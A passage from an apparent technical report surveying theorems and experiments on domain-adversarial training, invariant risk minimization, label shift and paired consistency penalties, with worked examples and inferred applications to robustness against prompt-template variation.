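| Invariant Gradient Alignment | None directly; favours updates that suit all environments | Problems with the same logic in several subjects, with worked solutions | No added loss; a mask on the gradient |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | None directly; favours the direction with the most weight among templates | Labels, and every example in a batch under every template | No added loss; a sign vote on the gradients |

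## Proofs about matching features across domains

Domain-adversarial training is based on a theorem that bounds a model's error in a new domain. Later theorems show that this training can increase that error and identify some of the conditions under which it does. All of these theorems concern matched distributions, meaning the features Φ(x) have the same distribution in every environment.

### The bound behind domain-adversarial training

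Suppose a developer has labeled film reviews, the source domain, and unlabeled book reviews, the target domain. A classifier h has an error rate ε_S(h) on the source, which the developer can measure, and an error rate ε_T(h) on the target, which the developer can't. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*,

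plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d depends on which classifiers the developer is willing to consider. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The largest such difference, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. The last term, λ*, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier reaches. Call that classifier h*. The proof takes three steps:

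1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or if h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½d.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

The two errors of h* sum to λ*, so adding these up gives the bound. If h is wrong on 5% of film reviews, ½d is 0.10, and the best single classifier is wrong on 2% of film reviews and 3% of book reviews, then h is wrong on at most 20% of book reviews.

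DANN lowers the first two terms of the bound, the source error through its label loss and the divergence through its reversed gradient. Nothing in its objective corresponds to λ*, which nobody can compute without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced the bound in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They stated it for a fixed representation and assumed that λ* is small for any reasonable one. They knew of exceptions but believed that realistic problems do not produce them.

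λ* is constant for a fixed representation, but DANN changes Φ during training, so λ* can rise. If training gives a positive film review and a negative book review the same vector, any classifier that receives only Φ(x) must be wrong on one of them. The rise isn't visible in the source error, because the book review has no label. The divergence may even fall, since the two domains overlap more.

The same early paper reports the two measurable terms, training loss and domain distance, for three fixed representations. The task was part-of-speech tagging, with training on financial news and testing on biomedical abstracts. The three million original features gave a training loss of 0.003, a domain distance of 1.796 out of a possible 2, and a target error of 25.3%. Random projections to 200 dimensions cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the training loss to 0.254 and the target error to 56.1%.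 A projection built from words that behave alike in both domains kept both terms low, with a training loss of 0.07 and a distance of 0.211, and had the lowest target error, 21.6%. A small distance alone is therefore of little use. A large distance also did limited harm in this experiment, since the original features came within four points of the lowest error.

### A perfect match with reversed labels

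Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) where the first two terms are zero but the target error is 100%. Each input is a single number x, and each label is 0 or 1.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform on (−1, 0) | Uniform on (1, 2) |
| Label is 1 when | x > −½ | x < 3/2 |
| Feature z = g(x) | x + 1 | x − 1 |
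| Distribution of z | Uniform on (0, 1) | Uniform on (0, 1) |
| Label is 1 when | z > ½ | z < ½ |

Before the map g, one classifier is right everywhere: it predicts 1 for x between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere. The map moves each domain by one unit so that they coincide exactly, and the labels now conflict. The source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 both land on z = 0.75, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. The same happens at every z apart from the midpoint. Whatever a classifier predicts there, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

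ε_S + ε_T = 1 for every classifier.

A classifier that predicts 1 for z > ½ has no source error but is always wrong on the target. One that always predicts 1 is wrong half the time in each domain. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds but gives no useful limit on target error, because g has raised λ* from 0 to 1.

A developer would have no warning, because here the source error is zero and the domain classifier does no better than chance. If Φ mapped every input to the same vector, the domains would also match, but the source error would be high.

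A different map avoids this failure. If target inputs go to 2 − x instead of x − 1, both domains are again uniform on (0, 1), and the label is 1 exactly when z > ½ in both. The two maps have the same source loss and domain loss, so DANN's objective does not favor the good one. Which map DANN learns would depend on the initial weights, the network's structure and the course of training.

### Lower bounds when label rates differ

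In the counterexample, half the inputs in each domain have label 1. When the domains differ in how often each label occurs, a difference known as label shift, every map that matches the distributions causes errors. Zhao and colleagues proved that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) ]²,

provided that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with logarithms to base 2, so it lies between 0 and 1.

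The proof bounds the distance between the source and target label distributions by the sum of three distances: from the source labels to the model's predictions on the source, from those predictions to its predictions on the target, and from the target predictions to the target labels. The first and third are small if the model is accurate in both domains. The second can't exceed the distance between the source and target features, because the predictions are computed from the features. If the labels are far apart and the features are close, the first or third distance must be large, so the model is inaccurate in at least one domain.

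Suppose positives make up 90% of one environment and 10% of the other. The label distance is then 0.73. If training brings the feature distance down to 0.4, the two errors must sum to at least 0.05. If training brings it down to zero, they must sum to at least 0.27, so closer matching raises the lower bound on their sum.

For exact matching, a simple argument gives a much higher figure. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved it in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for demographic groups, where some developers want a classifier to approve members of each group at the same rate. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" at the same rate q in both. In the first environment, 90% of inputs are positive, so the error is at least |0.9 − q|. In the second, where 10% are positive, it is at least |q − 0.1|. The two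 errors therefore sum to at least 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more. If the predicted rates differ by δ, the sum is at least 0.8 − δ.

Suppose each environment has 100 reviews, and Φ is 1 for 90 of them and 0 for the other ten. In the first environment, those 90 can be exactly the positive reviews, so the classifier makes no errors. The second environment has only ten positive reviews, so at least 80 negative ones must also have Φ = 1, and the classifier gets them wrong.

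The average error can hide this because, as Zhao and Gordon point out, it can stay small when one group is small. If the second environment supplied 5% of the data, an 80% error rate there would add only four percentage points to the average.

The argument also covers numerical answers such as star ratings. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves that if a model's predictions have the same distribution in two environments, its mean absolute errors in the two must sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions. This distance measures how far, on average, the values of one distribution must move to produce the other. If the true ratings average 4 stars in one environment and 2 in the other, the distance is at least 2, so the errors must sum to at least 2 stars.

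When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on three sets of digit images, target accuracy peaked early and then declined while source accuracy kept rising, which is consistent with their bound. The effect grew stronger when they removed 70% of the images of some digits from the source, which supports label shift as the explanation. The decline alone doesn't show that label shift is the cause, because a bad alignment like the one in the counterexample could also produce it.

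### Crossed templates and mixed instruction data

None of these proofs deals with prompts, so applying them to prompts, with each template as an environment, is an inference. If every review appears under every template, a design called crossed templates, the share of positive reviews is the same under each. The elementary bound and the bound of Zhao and colleagues are then both zero. Zhao and Gordon note more generally that their bound does not limit accuracy when the label is independent of the group.

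Crossing does not remove the other failure. Label rates are also equal in the counterexample, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is zero there, although the errors sum to 1. Crossed prompts are protected in a different way, because the developer usually knows the correct answer under every training template. If a map reversed the labels under one of these templates, the model would be wrong on every prompt with that template, and both the ordinary loss and a loss on matched pairs would penalize it. Neither loss gives direct protection under a template that is absent from training.

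Mixed instruction data are different because they combine many datasets, and the wording often correlates with the task, as in Sadrieh and Štefánik's collection. Suppose one dataset asks whether reviews are positive or negative, and another asks whether news stories are about sports or politics. If the features had the same distribution under both sets of templates, the model would answer "positive" as often for news stories as for reviews. With more than two possible answers, the minimum sum of the errors on the two datasets is the largest difference between the probabilities that their label distributions give to any set of answers. These tasks share no answers, so this difference is 1 and the errors sum to at least 1.

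Prompts from real users can have a weaker form of the same problem. If angry customers write in capitals more often than satisfied ones, prompts in capitals will contain complaints more often. Training the model to erase the difference between the two styles would also push it towards predicting complaints at the same rate in both.

A developer can avoid much of this by matching features only across templates for the same dataset, applied to the same examples. Paired losses such as PPCL do this automatically because they compare prompts with the same answer.

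The bound also assumes that the model's answer depends only on the matched features. That assumption fails if training matches only one token's state in a middle layer of a transformer, since later layers can still recover the template from earlier tokens. The bound applies if training matches the final state from which the model produces a one-word answer.

A small experiment could test a prediction that follows from these points. It would use one set of reviews and two templates to build two training sets. In the first, each review appears under both templates. In the second, 90% of the reviews under template 1 are positive, compared with only 10% of those under template 2. The experimenter would add a loss that matches the distributions of the final state under the two templates, and gradually increase its weight. As the distributions get closer, accuracy on held-out data with the same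 mix should fall for the second set, and should fall much less, or not at all, for the first. The fall for the second set follows from the mathematics once the match is close enough. The result for the first is an open question, because matching might harm accuracy for other reasons.

### Matching within each label

One response to the lower bounds is to match distributions only within each label. A perfect classifier satisfies this requirement even if the label rates differ. Matching within labels also rules out the map g in the counterexample, which puts inputs with label 1 in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. In the fairness literature, the corresponding requirement on predictions is equalized odds, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups.

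Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give a guarantee for this approach. They call the requirement generalized label shift. If a representation meets it,

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 × (the highest error rate on any single label in the source).

Under generalized label shift, if a classifier misclassifies at most 4% of the source examples of each label, its source and target error rates sum to at most 8%, however much the label rates differ between the domains. A representation that maps every input to the same vector also satisfies generalized label shift, but a classifier using it gets every example of at least one label wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing.

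Replacing the missing target labels with the model's own predictions doesn't avoid the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues. CDAN, a variant of DANN, gives the domain classifier the product of the features and the predictions, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the bound still applies.

Their solution for unlabeled targets is to reweight the source. Each source example with label y receives the weight

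w_y = (rate of y in the target) / (rate of y in the source),

and training then matches the weighted source features to the target features. If positives make up 90% of the source and 10% of the target, the weights are 1/9 for positives and 9 for negatives. The weighted source has the target's proportions, so matching no longer forces negatives onto positives.

The weights depend on unknown target rates, but we can estimate them from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of each label in the source and predicts "positive" for 18% of target inputs. In the source, 81% of inputs are positives labeled positive and 1% are negatives labeled positive, so 0.81 w₊ + 0.01 w₋ = 0.18. The inputs labeled negative give a second equation, 0.09 w₊ + 0.09 w₋ = 0.82. Solving the two equations gives the correct weights, w₊ = 1/9 and w₋ = 9.

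This method is circular because the equations are guaranteed to give the right weights only if the features already match within each label, and the weights are meant to help produce that match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after each pass through the data and acknowledge that the weights are not guaranteed to converge to the true values.

The reweighted DANN still beat the original on all 100 digit-recognition tasks with different label rates, by 6.55 points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in label rates. In a separate test of the method's parts, using the true weights on digits with unbalanced labels, reweighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.24% to 84.52%, while reweighting only the domain loss raised it to 94.41%. This is good evidence that the unweighted matching caused most of the damage. The scores are the best that each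 run reached on the test set during training, so they leave out any later decline.

### Differences that no map of the features can remove

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that under label shift no feature transformation Φ can make the joint distribution of features and labels the same in both domains. This is because the joint distribution includes the label rates, and changing Φ does not change how many reviews are positive.

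They also prove that, under label shift, feature distributions cannot match both overall and within each label unless the representation loses information about the label. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive in one environment and 10% in the other, and let P and N be the feature distributions of positive and negative reviews, the same in both environments. The overall distributions are then 0.9P + 0.1N and 0.1P + 0.9N. These are equal only if P = N, in which case the features contain no information about sentiment. Some methods add a loss for each kind of matching, and these losses therefore conflict.

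The first theorem is less pessimistic than it sounds, since Luo and Ren show that matching features within each label still allows a classifier with no errors in either domain if the labels do not overlap in the feature space. If the labels do overlap, a classifier's error rate can differ between environments even when the features match perfectly within each label. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of positives and 2% of negatives in every environment has an error rate of 9.2% where positives make up 90% of the data and 2.8% where they make up 10%. If the environments are prompt templates, a developer might mistake this 6.4-point gap for prompt sensitivity. Scoring every template on the same examples avoids this mistake.

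Overlap also conflicts with the aim of IRM. Suppose a feature vector is equally common among positive and negative reviews. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review with this vector is positive equals the environment's share of positive reviews, which is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. No single classifier is best in both, even though the features match within each label. Luo and Ren prove that if features match within each label and the label weights are correct, every classifier has the same expected loss on the weighted source as on the target. Crossed templates make the weights unnecessary because each label has the same rate under every template.

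All these corrections assume that the developer has at least unlabeled data from the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave the case with no target data to future work. For prompts, this case occurs when a user writes in a template that the training data did not include.

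## Proofs about how many training environments are needed, and of what kind

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for environments absent from training. But if the training environments are too few, or differ in the wrong ways, a feature can have the same best classifier in all of them and still fail in new ones.

### Linear models

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with two kinds of features. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and the features are

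z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

The invariant features z_c have the same relationship to the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e also help predict the label, but their means and variance change between environments. The model receives an input x = f(z_c, z_e), from which it could in principle recover both kinds of features. Data from each environment is unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a small sample.

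When f and the learned features are linear, there is a sharp threshold. With E training environments:

- If E > d_e, every linear solution that meets the IRM constraint and makes any use of its features ignores the environmental ones. The proof excludes only degenerate coincidences among the environments.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution meets the constraint while using d_e + 1 − E directions of the environmental features. Its training error is lower than that of the best predictor based on invariant features alone.

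IRM picks the solution with the lowest training loss among those that meet its constraint, so in the second case it picks one that relies on environmental features.

For example, suppose reviews come from two sites, and let y be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Let a be the length of a review and b its number of exclamation marks, both rescaled to have variance 1. The means of (a, b) are (3y, y) at site 1 and (y, 3y) at site 2. Neither feature alone passes the IRM test, because each predicts the label more strongly at one site than at the other. Their sum passes, because it has mean 4y and variance 2 at both sites, so if positive and negative reviews are equally common, the log-odds of a positive label are 4(a + b) at both.

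The sign of a + b gives the correct label 99.8% of the time. An invariant feature with mean y and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time, so a + b looks much better in training. At a third site, where the means are (−1, −1) for positive reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones, a + b is right 8% of the time. If the third site had been in the training data, no informative combination of a and b would have passed.

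Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. When E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses no invariant features can meet the constraint, and it beats the best invariant predictor in every environment where its combination of environmental features is a stronger signal than the invariant features.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that d − r + d/r environments are enough for inputs of dimension d and learned features of rank r. With 10 invariant features and 100 environmental ones (d = 110), and r = 10, that is 111 environments, compared with 101 under the newer theorem. Most datasets have far fewer than either number.

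### Non-linear models

In the linear case, each new environment removes one direction that a wrong solution could use. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor to show that this reasoning does not hold for non-linear features. They draw a ball around each training environment's means in the space of environmental features, large enough to contain almost all of its data. The predictor's representation contains only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier uses them exactly as an ordinarily trained one would.

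The share of training data outside the balls is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. For ε = 2 and 200 environmental features, that is about one example in 70 billion. On the training data this predictor is practically indistinguishable from the ideal one, and its IRM penalty is close to zero.

In a new environment whose means lie far from all the training means, nearly every input falls outside the balls, so the model behaves as if it had received ordinary training. If the environmental features also reverse their relationship to the label strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. With ten training environments and ε = 2, more than 99.9% of inputs fall outside the balls once the new means are only about 4.4 times as far from the training means as a typical example is from its own mean.

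The proof shows that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It also requires training environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorize them. Prompt templates meet this condition, since two templates seldom produce the same text. A language model could therefore learn to ignore wording under the templates it was trained on but behave as before under all others. Tests on the training templates would not reveal this spurious invariance. The extension to prompts is an inference.

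Guarantees for non-linear models need further assumptions. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden variables produce the input in the same way in every environment, and that the distribution of these variables, given the label and the environment, belongs to a broad exponential family. They can then recover the variables up to simple transformations, identify the direct causes of the label and predict from those alone. A template changes how a review becomes a prompt, so the first assumption could hold for prompts only if the template were one of the hidden variables.

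### A weaker test in practice

Even with enough environments, the practical version of IRM can fail because its constraint is weaker than the full one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two-bit inputs. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, differs from Y with probability α in every environment. The second, X₂, differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments. In the image version of the problem, X₁ is the shape of a handwritten digit and X₂ is its color.

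The table gives the losses, ½(prediction − Y)², in a test environment with β = 0.9, where X₂ usually has the wrong sign. In the "linear version", the classifier on top of the features can only multiply them by a number. IRMv1 approaches this version as its penalty weight λ grows.

| Method | α = 0.25; training β = 0.1 and 0.2 | α = 0.1; training β = 0.2 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.28 |
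| Full IRM | 0.375 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case, X₂ is the better signal during training. The ordinary model relies on it and predicts the wrong sign 90% of the time in the test environment. Both versions of IRM predict +0.5 or −0.5 from X₁ alone, and their loss is the same in every environment.

In the second case, X₁ is the better signal. When X₁ = +1, the ordinary model predicts 0.94 if X₂ agrees with it and 0.45 if it doesn't. Full IRM predicts 0.8 either way. The linear version predicts 0.96 and 0.29, so it relies on X₂ even more than the ordinary model does.

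With squared loss, the linear version accepts a predictor f if

E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)·Y]

in every training environment. The faulty predictor passes: both sides are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second. But when both bits are +1, the true average of Y is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so the prediction of 0.956 is too high in both. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5, and the prediction of 0.294 is too low. The two errors cancel in the one-number check. Full IRM compares the averages separately for each value of the representation and rejects the predictor.

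Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because both sides of the equation change linearly with β, so a predictor that passes at two values of β passes at all of them. According to Kamath and colleagues, the linear version still chooses the faulty predictor when the average β in training is below about 0.28, and chooses the correct one when the average is between 0.29 and 0.71.

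The failure is milder than it looks from the losses. All three trained predictors in the second case take their sign from X₁, so all three would be 90% accurate in the test environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with the same settings, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

Sampling noise can also make the linear version fail. With three environments where α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it finds a useful predictor. But if small samples shift these probabilities, even by no more than 0.005, the only predictor it allows is the one that always outputs zero. A developer therefore can't simply make λ as large as possible, and there is no established method for choosing it.

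The same paper also proves that almost any two environments reveal every invariance that full IRM can detect if a parameter such as β generates all the environments, inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter (smooth enough that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere). Continuity alone is not enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family in which some invariances hold for every parameter value below ¼ and fail above it. It is hard to see what the parameter would be for prompt templates. Nothing about a prompt phrased as a question and one phrased as a command determines how a model will respond to one formatted as a table, so this guarantee probably doesn't carry over.

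### Environments that nobody recorded

IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, and that information is often missing. A log of real user requests, for example, has no column for the template. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to guess the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

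1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model's IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model with IRM or another method that uses groups.

If the reference model relies only on color, one optimal division puts the digits whose color matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Color then predicts opposite labels in the two groups, so training strongly pushes the new model to ignore it. On colored digits, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. The highest possible accuracy was 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

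EIIL also worked on text. In detecting toxic online comments, it raised the lowest accuracy for any identity group from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for a method that was given the groups. Group labels still influenced EIIL's result indirectly, because Creager and colleagues tuned every method using worst-group accuracy on validation data.

EIIL depends on a reference model that has learned the wrong feature. When fewer than 10% of the labels in the digit experiment were wrong, shape predicted the label better than color did. The reference model then relied on shape, the right feature, and EIIL generalized poorly because the new model learned from EIIL's groups to ignore shape.

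Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this kind of risk using only inputs and labels. Their example again has two binary features. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced exactly these data:

- X₁ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
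- X₂ matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while X₁ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The stable feature is X₁ in the first process and X₂ in the second. The pooled data alone don't show which process produced them, so an algorithm that receives only those data will select the wrong feature for one of the two processes. Lin and colleagues tested this with digits, using a second dataset in which color was stable and shape was not. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original dataset and 17.8% on the second. IRM with the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

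They solve this by forming the groups from additional information recorded with each example, such as its date or location. This information has to meet two conditions. First, once the invariant features are known, it must not be possible to predict the label better by using any grouping based on this information. Second, for every unstable feature, at least one grouping must show that the feature's relationship to the label changes between groups. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are both sufficient and necessary for their method to select the right features.

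They illustrate the first condition with satellite data. A model trained to classify land cover outside Africa was 66.1% accurate in Africa when locations defined the groups and 62.5% accurate when climate variables defined them. They attribute the difference to climate's own value in predicting land cover.

A developer who writes the templates knows which one produced each prompt, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to ordinary multi-template fine-tuning. It does apply to logs of user requests. Grouping these by date might meet the first condition, but grouping them by the web form the customer used would not if one form is for complaints and the task is to detect complaints. The groups that EIIL infers could separate easy content from hard content, because a reference model makes mistakes on difficult reviews as well as on unusual wording. These applications to prompts are inferences.

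### Crossed templates and the IRM penalty

With crossed templates, IRM has very little to do. The following argument is an inference from the definitions and doesn't come from a published result on prompts. Let r be the review and t the template. The label depends only on the review, and the design makes the template independent of it, so

P(Y = 1 | r, t) = P(Y = 1 | r).

The best possible predictor outputs this probability, p(r), under every template, provided that the review can be read from the prompt. Under each template, 80% of the prompts that receive the prediction 0.8 are positive. The same classifier is therefore best for every template, so the best predictor already satisfies the IRM constraint. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary training and IRM have the same solution, because there is no varying correlation for the penalty to remove.

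In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the environmental features have mean y·μ_e, so they carry information about the label. The features of a crossed template have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, so their mean does not depend on y. The threshold E > d_e therefore does not determine how many crossed templates a developer needs.

A real model may still fall short of the best predictor and do worse under one template than under the others. But training can then remove the IRMv1 penalty just by lowering the model's confidence, as noted earlier. Crossed templates also can't expose shortcuts in the reviews themselves. If one director's films usually get good reviews, the director's name predicts the label equally well under every template, so it looks stable.

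Templates pose a further problem as environments because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the full IRM constraint compares two environments only at representations that both can produce. If Φ(x) records the template, no representation occurs under two templates, and the constraint holds automatically. The classifier could then predict opposite labels from the same sentiment feature under two templates without violating the constraint.

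This matters most when the data are not crossed and positive reviews are more common under one template than under another. A model can then use the template to predict the label, and full IRM with templates as environments doesn't prevent this, because representations from different templates need not overlap.

IRM would fit better if the template played the role of color and the environments were sources of data. For example, two websites might both contain reviews in capitals and in ordinary type. If capitals indicate a negative review 90% of the time on one site and 80% on the other, IRM can detect that the relationship is unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold then becomes relevant again. In their linear model, there would have to be more websites than wording features whose relationship to the label varies.

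### What a set of pairs can remove

PPCL and similar methods use pairs of prompt variants, which IRM does not. The case of a linear predictor shows how much can be learned from these pairs. The derivation below is original to this report, but it uses only elementary algebra and has a close published counterpart.

Let the score be f(x) = θᵀΦ(x), with Φ fixed. For k pairs of prompt variants, write δ_i for the difference between the two representations in pair i. A consistency penalty is

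λ Σ_i (θᵀδ_i)².

The penalty is zero exactly when θ is perpendicular to every δ_i. The differences span at most k directions, so k pairs remove at most k directions from the predictor. If the penalty is zero and a new template shifts a representation by v, the part of v in the span of the training differences does not affect the score. The remainder, u, changes the score by θᵀu, which the penalty does not limit.

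For example, let Φ record sentiment, separators and capital letters, and let the initial weights be θ = (2, 1, 1). The model labels a review positive if its score is above zero. The training pairs differ only in their separators, so every δ is a multiple of (0, 1, 0), and a strong penalty sets the separator weight to zero. A negative review with sentiment −1 now scores −2 whichever separators the prompt uses. But a new template that adds 3 to the capital-letter feature raises the score to +1, so the model labels the review positive.

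When templates always change several features in the same proportion, the penalty constrains only the features' combined effect. If every pair differs by (0, 1, 1), because separators and capitalization change together, the penalty only requires the last two weights to sum to zero. The weights (2, 1, −1) meet this requirement, but a template that changes only the separators still changes the score. Adding a third template that changes the two features in a different proportion would force both weights to zero.

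The number of pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how much the penalty covers. If a template shifts every review's representation by the same vector, 1,000 reviews under two templates supply 1,000 pairs but only one direction. In general, T templates with constant shifts remove at most T − 1 directions. Similarly, in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, E environments remove E − 1 of the d_e environmental directions, leaving d_e + 1 − E available. The two methods remove directions for different reasons, but the number of environments limits both. Pairs can remove more directions when a template's effect depends on the review, since each review may then contribute a new one.

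If each template shifts the model's internal vector by a constant amount, the 4 to 12 templates per dataset in Sadrieh and Štefánik's collection would remove only 3 to 11 directions from a vector that may contain 4,096 numbers. Combining datasets adds more directions because their templates differ. Formatting probably affects far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the gap between the directions removed and those it affects may be smaller than these numbers imply.

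The model won't necessarily use a direction that the penalty leaves unconstrained. The ordinary loss still acts on every direction that appears in the training data, and it favors using those that predict the label. If the training representations have no component in some direction, gradient descent leaves the predictor's weight there at its initial value. In a language model that value comes from pretraining, so any existing sensitivity to that direction would persist.

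Faulty pairs can train the model to ignore differences in meaning. For example, if a paraphrase drops the word "not", the pair's difference vector includes sentiment, and the penalty pushes the model to ignore sentiment as well.

The derivation is exact only for a fixed representation Φ. Fine-tuning a language model also changes Φ, which could suppress formatting in general or only under the training templates. We can't predict which from the linear count.

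### Conditional variance penalties

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) is the closest published counterpart. It divides the causes of an image into core features, such as the shape of an object, and style features, such as brightness or pose. The method groups images that share both a label and an identity, such as photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and adds the variance of the predictions within each group to the ordinary loss. For a group of two, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions, so the method penalizes the same quantity as in the derivation above. The method can also group an image with a transformed copy of itself, which is the nearest analogue of a prompt variant.

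Not every example needs to be grouped with another. In one artificial problem with 20,000 examples, about 500 grouped examples were enough to reduce the error after a change of style from 51% to almost zero.

Their first theorem covers logistic regression on images in which q style features act linearly. As the changes in style grow arbitrarily large, the loss of an ordinary model grows without limit. With an infinitely strong variance penalty and enough data, the loss approaches the best worst-case value that any such predictor can reach. The theorem requires at least q grouped examples, where a group of two counts as one and a group of three as two. This matches the derivation, in which q directions need at least q differences.

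Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also assume that style varies continuously in all q directions. Two photographs of one person usually differ a little in pose, light and background, so almost every new pair contributes a new direction. Templates violate this assumption because a developer has only a few of them. A thousand reviews, each put into the same two templates, would satisfy the theorem's count for up to 1,000 style features, but might remove only one direction. A developer would need to count the distinct directions in which the representations differ.

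### Counterfactual invariance in text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal for single texts. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

If Z is the template, this is the matched-pairs requirement for outputs, extended to every possible template. Training pairs enforce it only for the templates that the developer included.

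Veitch and colleagues mainly address the case without pairs, in which a developer can match only distributions. The causal relationship between text and label determines which distributions to match. A film critic's rating influences the text of the review, so an invariant predictor's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of Z within each rating. A product review's text instead influences its helpfulness score, because readers vote after reading it. If a common cause links Z to the score, the outputs must have the same overall distribution for every value of Z, which in general conflicts with the requirement for film reviews.

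These conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because matching distributions, even within each label, doesn't guarantee matched pairs.

Veitch and colleagues tested the conditions by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on clothing reviews. They added a marker to common words such as "the" to carry information about Z, which was correlated with the rating. They then switched the marker in each test review. The penalty that matched outputs within each rating reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the overall penalty. In a second experiment with real variation in sentiment, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive when the penalty didn't fit the causal structure. The first experiment used the same marker in training and testing, so it didn't test whether the invariance extends to unfamiliar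 changes.

A developer who uses crossed templates doesn't have to choose between the two penalties, because paired examples can be used to enforce the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but caution that models may not generalize well from such examples, as one would expect from the linear derivation.

### A prediction about the variety of templates

The proofs and the derivation together suggest that the variety of templates should matter more than the number of paired examples. This is an inference, which a developer could test with two training sets of 16,000 prompts each. One set would contain 8,000 reviews, each in 2 templates, and the other 1,000 reviews, each in 16 templates that differ in separators, capitalization, word order and type of question. With the same consistency loss, the second set should produce a model that is more stable on unfamiliar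 templates, unless 1,000 reviews are too few to learn the task.

The gain should also be larger on some test templates than on others. It should be largest on templates that combine familiar changes in new ways, such as a separator and a question that were both seen in training but never together, and smallest on templates with a kind of change that no training pair contained. Controlled experiments that vary the number of templates test part of this prediction. Equal gains on both kinds of template would count against the linear account and suggest that fine-tuning makes the model less sensitive to format in general.

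## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

The proofs show what can go wrong under stated assumptions, but not how often it does on real data. In benchmarks that test this, researchers train several methods on the same environments and score them on one left out of training, a task known as domain generalization. This is harder than the task Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for, because the developer doesn't have even unlabeled data from the new environment.

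### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published results for more than thirty domain generalization methods, but with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under the same conditions.

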